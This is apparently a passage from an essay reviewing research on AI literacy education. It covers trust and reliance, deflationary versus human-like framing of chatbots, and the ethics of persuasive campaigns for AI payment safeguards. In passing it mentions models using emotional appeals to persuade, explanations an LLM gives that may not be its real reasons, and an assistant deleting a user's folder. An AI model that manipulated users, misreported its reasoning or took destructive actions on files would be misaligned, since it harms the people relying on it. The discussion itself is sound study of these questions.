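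The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but neither these ratings nor trust in AI explained why fewer people gave in. Perhaps the questionnaire didn't measure what they had learned. They may also have learned more about persuasion than about LLMs, since the tutorial had them write persuasive messages and showed how a model can use emotional appeals. Clerc and colleagues likewise found that pupils' opinions of AI and of their own thinking habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot, so a course that raises literacy scores may not have changed people's behavior.

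People who took the tutorial seemed to resist legitimate requests as well as the suspicious one, so it may have taught them to resist requests in general more than to spot suspicious ones. Fan and colleagues didn't test how long the effect lasted. Of the trials described here, only the French one measured behaviour after a delay, which was two days.

### Why less knowledge can mean more enthusiasm

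Teaching people about AI can also make them less keen to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it, based on the cross-country data and six further studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. These people saw AI as less capable and more ethically concerning, but were more likely to have used it and to want others to use it, according to the researchers' own account, republished by beSpacific as *Why Understanding AI Doesn’t Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It*.

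Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how AI works are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. The link was weaker for tasks that don't seem to require such qualities. The link may also depend on the product. In one study's data, literacy did not significantly predict how often people used text tools such as chatbots once age and other demographic differences were taken into account.

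Enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to whether someone thinks it is harmless, because a person can find AI both troubling and wonderful, and use it anyway. A lesson that makes AI seem ordinary could lead people to use it less without making them better at recognising danger.

### What should people learn?

Some educators favour deflationary accounts, which stress that AI is less than it seems. The 12 guidelines in *Generative AI Literacy* include the lessons that generative AI lacks social cognition, displays "fake empathy" and doesn't know things as humans do. They are meant to stop people from trusting it too much, especially as a companion, and they cite deaths of adults and children that news reports have linked to chatbots. They leave out how the models work, on the grounds that knowing this is unlikely to improve how people use them. The results from Estonia and from the writing assistant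 are consistent with that view.

Lin warns that deflating people's view of LLMs can go too far. Someone who has learned that an LLM is "just autocomplete" may assume that it can only produce text. But an assistant with access to a person's files can predict a command to delete a folder, which other software then carries out. Lin argues that treating LLMs as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse, and that treating them as near-persons diverts attention to premature questions about AI rights.

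Both sides have little evidence for their assumptions about how people will react. Chen and colleagues found the most trust among people who had learned to see LLMs as tools, even though deflationary teaching is supposed to reduce trust. A more human-like description can make people warier. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI when researchers presented it as having values. None of these trials tested Lin's concern that people who think of AI as autocomplete give it too much access to their files or accounts.

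The dispute is partly about different products, whose users need to be told different things. A lonely teenager talking to a companion app may most need to hear that warm words don't show that anyone cares. An office worker setting up an agent needs to know which files it can change and whether it can send emails by itself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests correcting specific misconceptions, such as the assumption that the reasons an LLM gives for its answer are the real ones.

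Lessons about AI's limitations also go out of date. *Generative AI Literacy* advises users to repeat earlier information because generative AI has only short-term memory, but ChatGPT can now draw on past chats. The guidelines do tell learners to keep up with changes. A habit of asking what a product can currently access would probably stay useful longer than a list of what it can't do.

### Persuasion and manipulation

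Suppose a campaign wants a law requiring a person to approve every payment that an AI agent makes. Its staff know that describing AI as autonomous slightly raised perceived harm in the experiments with the fictional assistant Corion. They could make a film about an agent that longs to be free. If the film worked, people might support a sensible law because of a belief that the staff don't hold.

Companies are similarly tempted to make AI seem more wonderful than it is. Longoni and two colleagues, who linked low AI literacy to enthusiasm for AI, suggest that preserving its aura of magic could help companies win customers. In *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It*, the American Marketing Association (2025) asks where marketers should draw the line between exciting people and misleading them.

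Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but a common view is that it bypasses people's judgment instead of giving them reasons to consider. Lying is the obvious example. A film that tells only true stories could also manipulate people if it left out everything that might lead them to a different conclusion. Disputed claims are harder to judge. A campaigner might say that chatbots have intentions when asking for regulation, and a company might say that chatbots only predict text when a customer complains. Each can find experts who agree. Either claim becomes manipulative when the speaker chooses it for its effect and hides the disagreement.

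Every explanation emphasises something, so nobody can avoid influencing people, but some kinds of influence are easier to defend openly. The campaigners could comfortably tell viewers that they are showing what the agent can access because the law would limit it, but they would be embarrassed to say that they chose a story because it frightens people. Admitting to the influence may not remove it, however. Fan and colleagues cite research in which messages remained persuasive even when labelled as written by AI. It is therefore useful to ask whether people would object if they knew how the campaigners had chosen their message.

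Researchers sometimes mislead people too, but they can correct it afterwards, whereas the organizers of a public campaign can't gather their audience again to explain what was untrue. Puppart and Aru, for example, told their students that the study was about motivation and revealed its real purpose at the end.

The alternative is to explain what the safeguard does and let people judge. For the payments law, the campaign could say that an agent may misread an invoice and pay the wrong company, and that the law would give someone a chance to notice. It should also say that approvals take time, and that busy people may click "yes" without reading. People can weigh all this without deciding whether the agent has aims of its own. Some will still oppose the law, perhaps because they would rather risk a few small mistakes than approve every small payment.

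This approach may win less support than a frightening film, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is close might consider the film justified. But people whose support depends on a false belief could withdraw it when they learn the truth, and they may then distrust accurate warnings too.

Researchers could test whether an explanation of AI improves people's judgment of safeguards. They would describe a useful version of the law to some people and a useless version to others, such as one that requires approval only after the money has gone. As with good and bad advice, they would then subtract support for the useless version from support for the useful one. A good explanation should increase this difference, while a film that merely frightens people would probably raise support for both versions.
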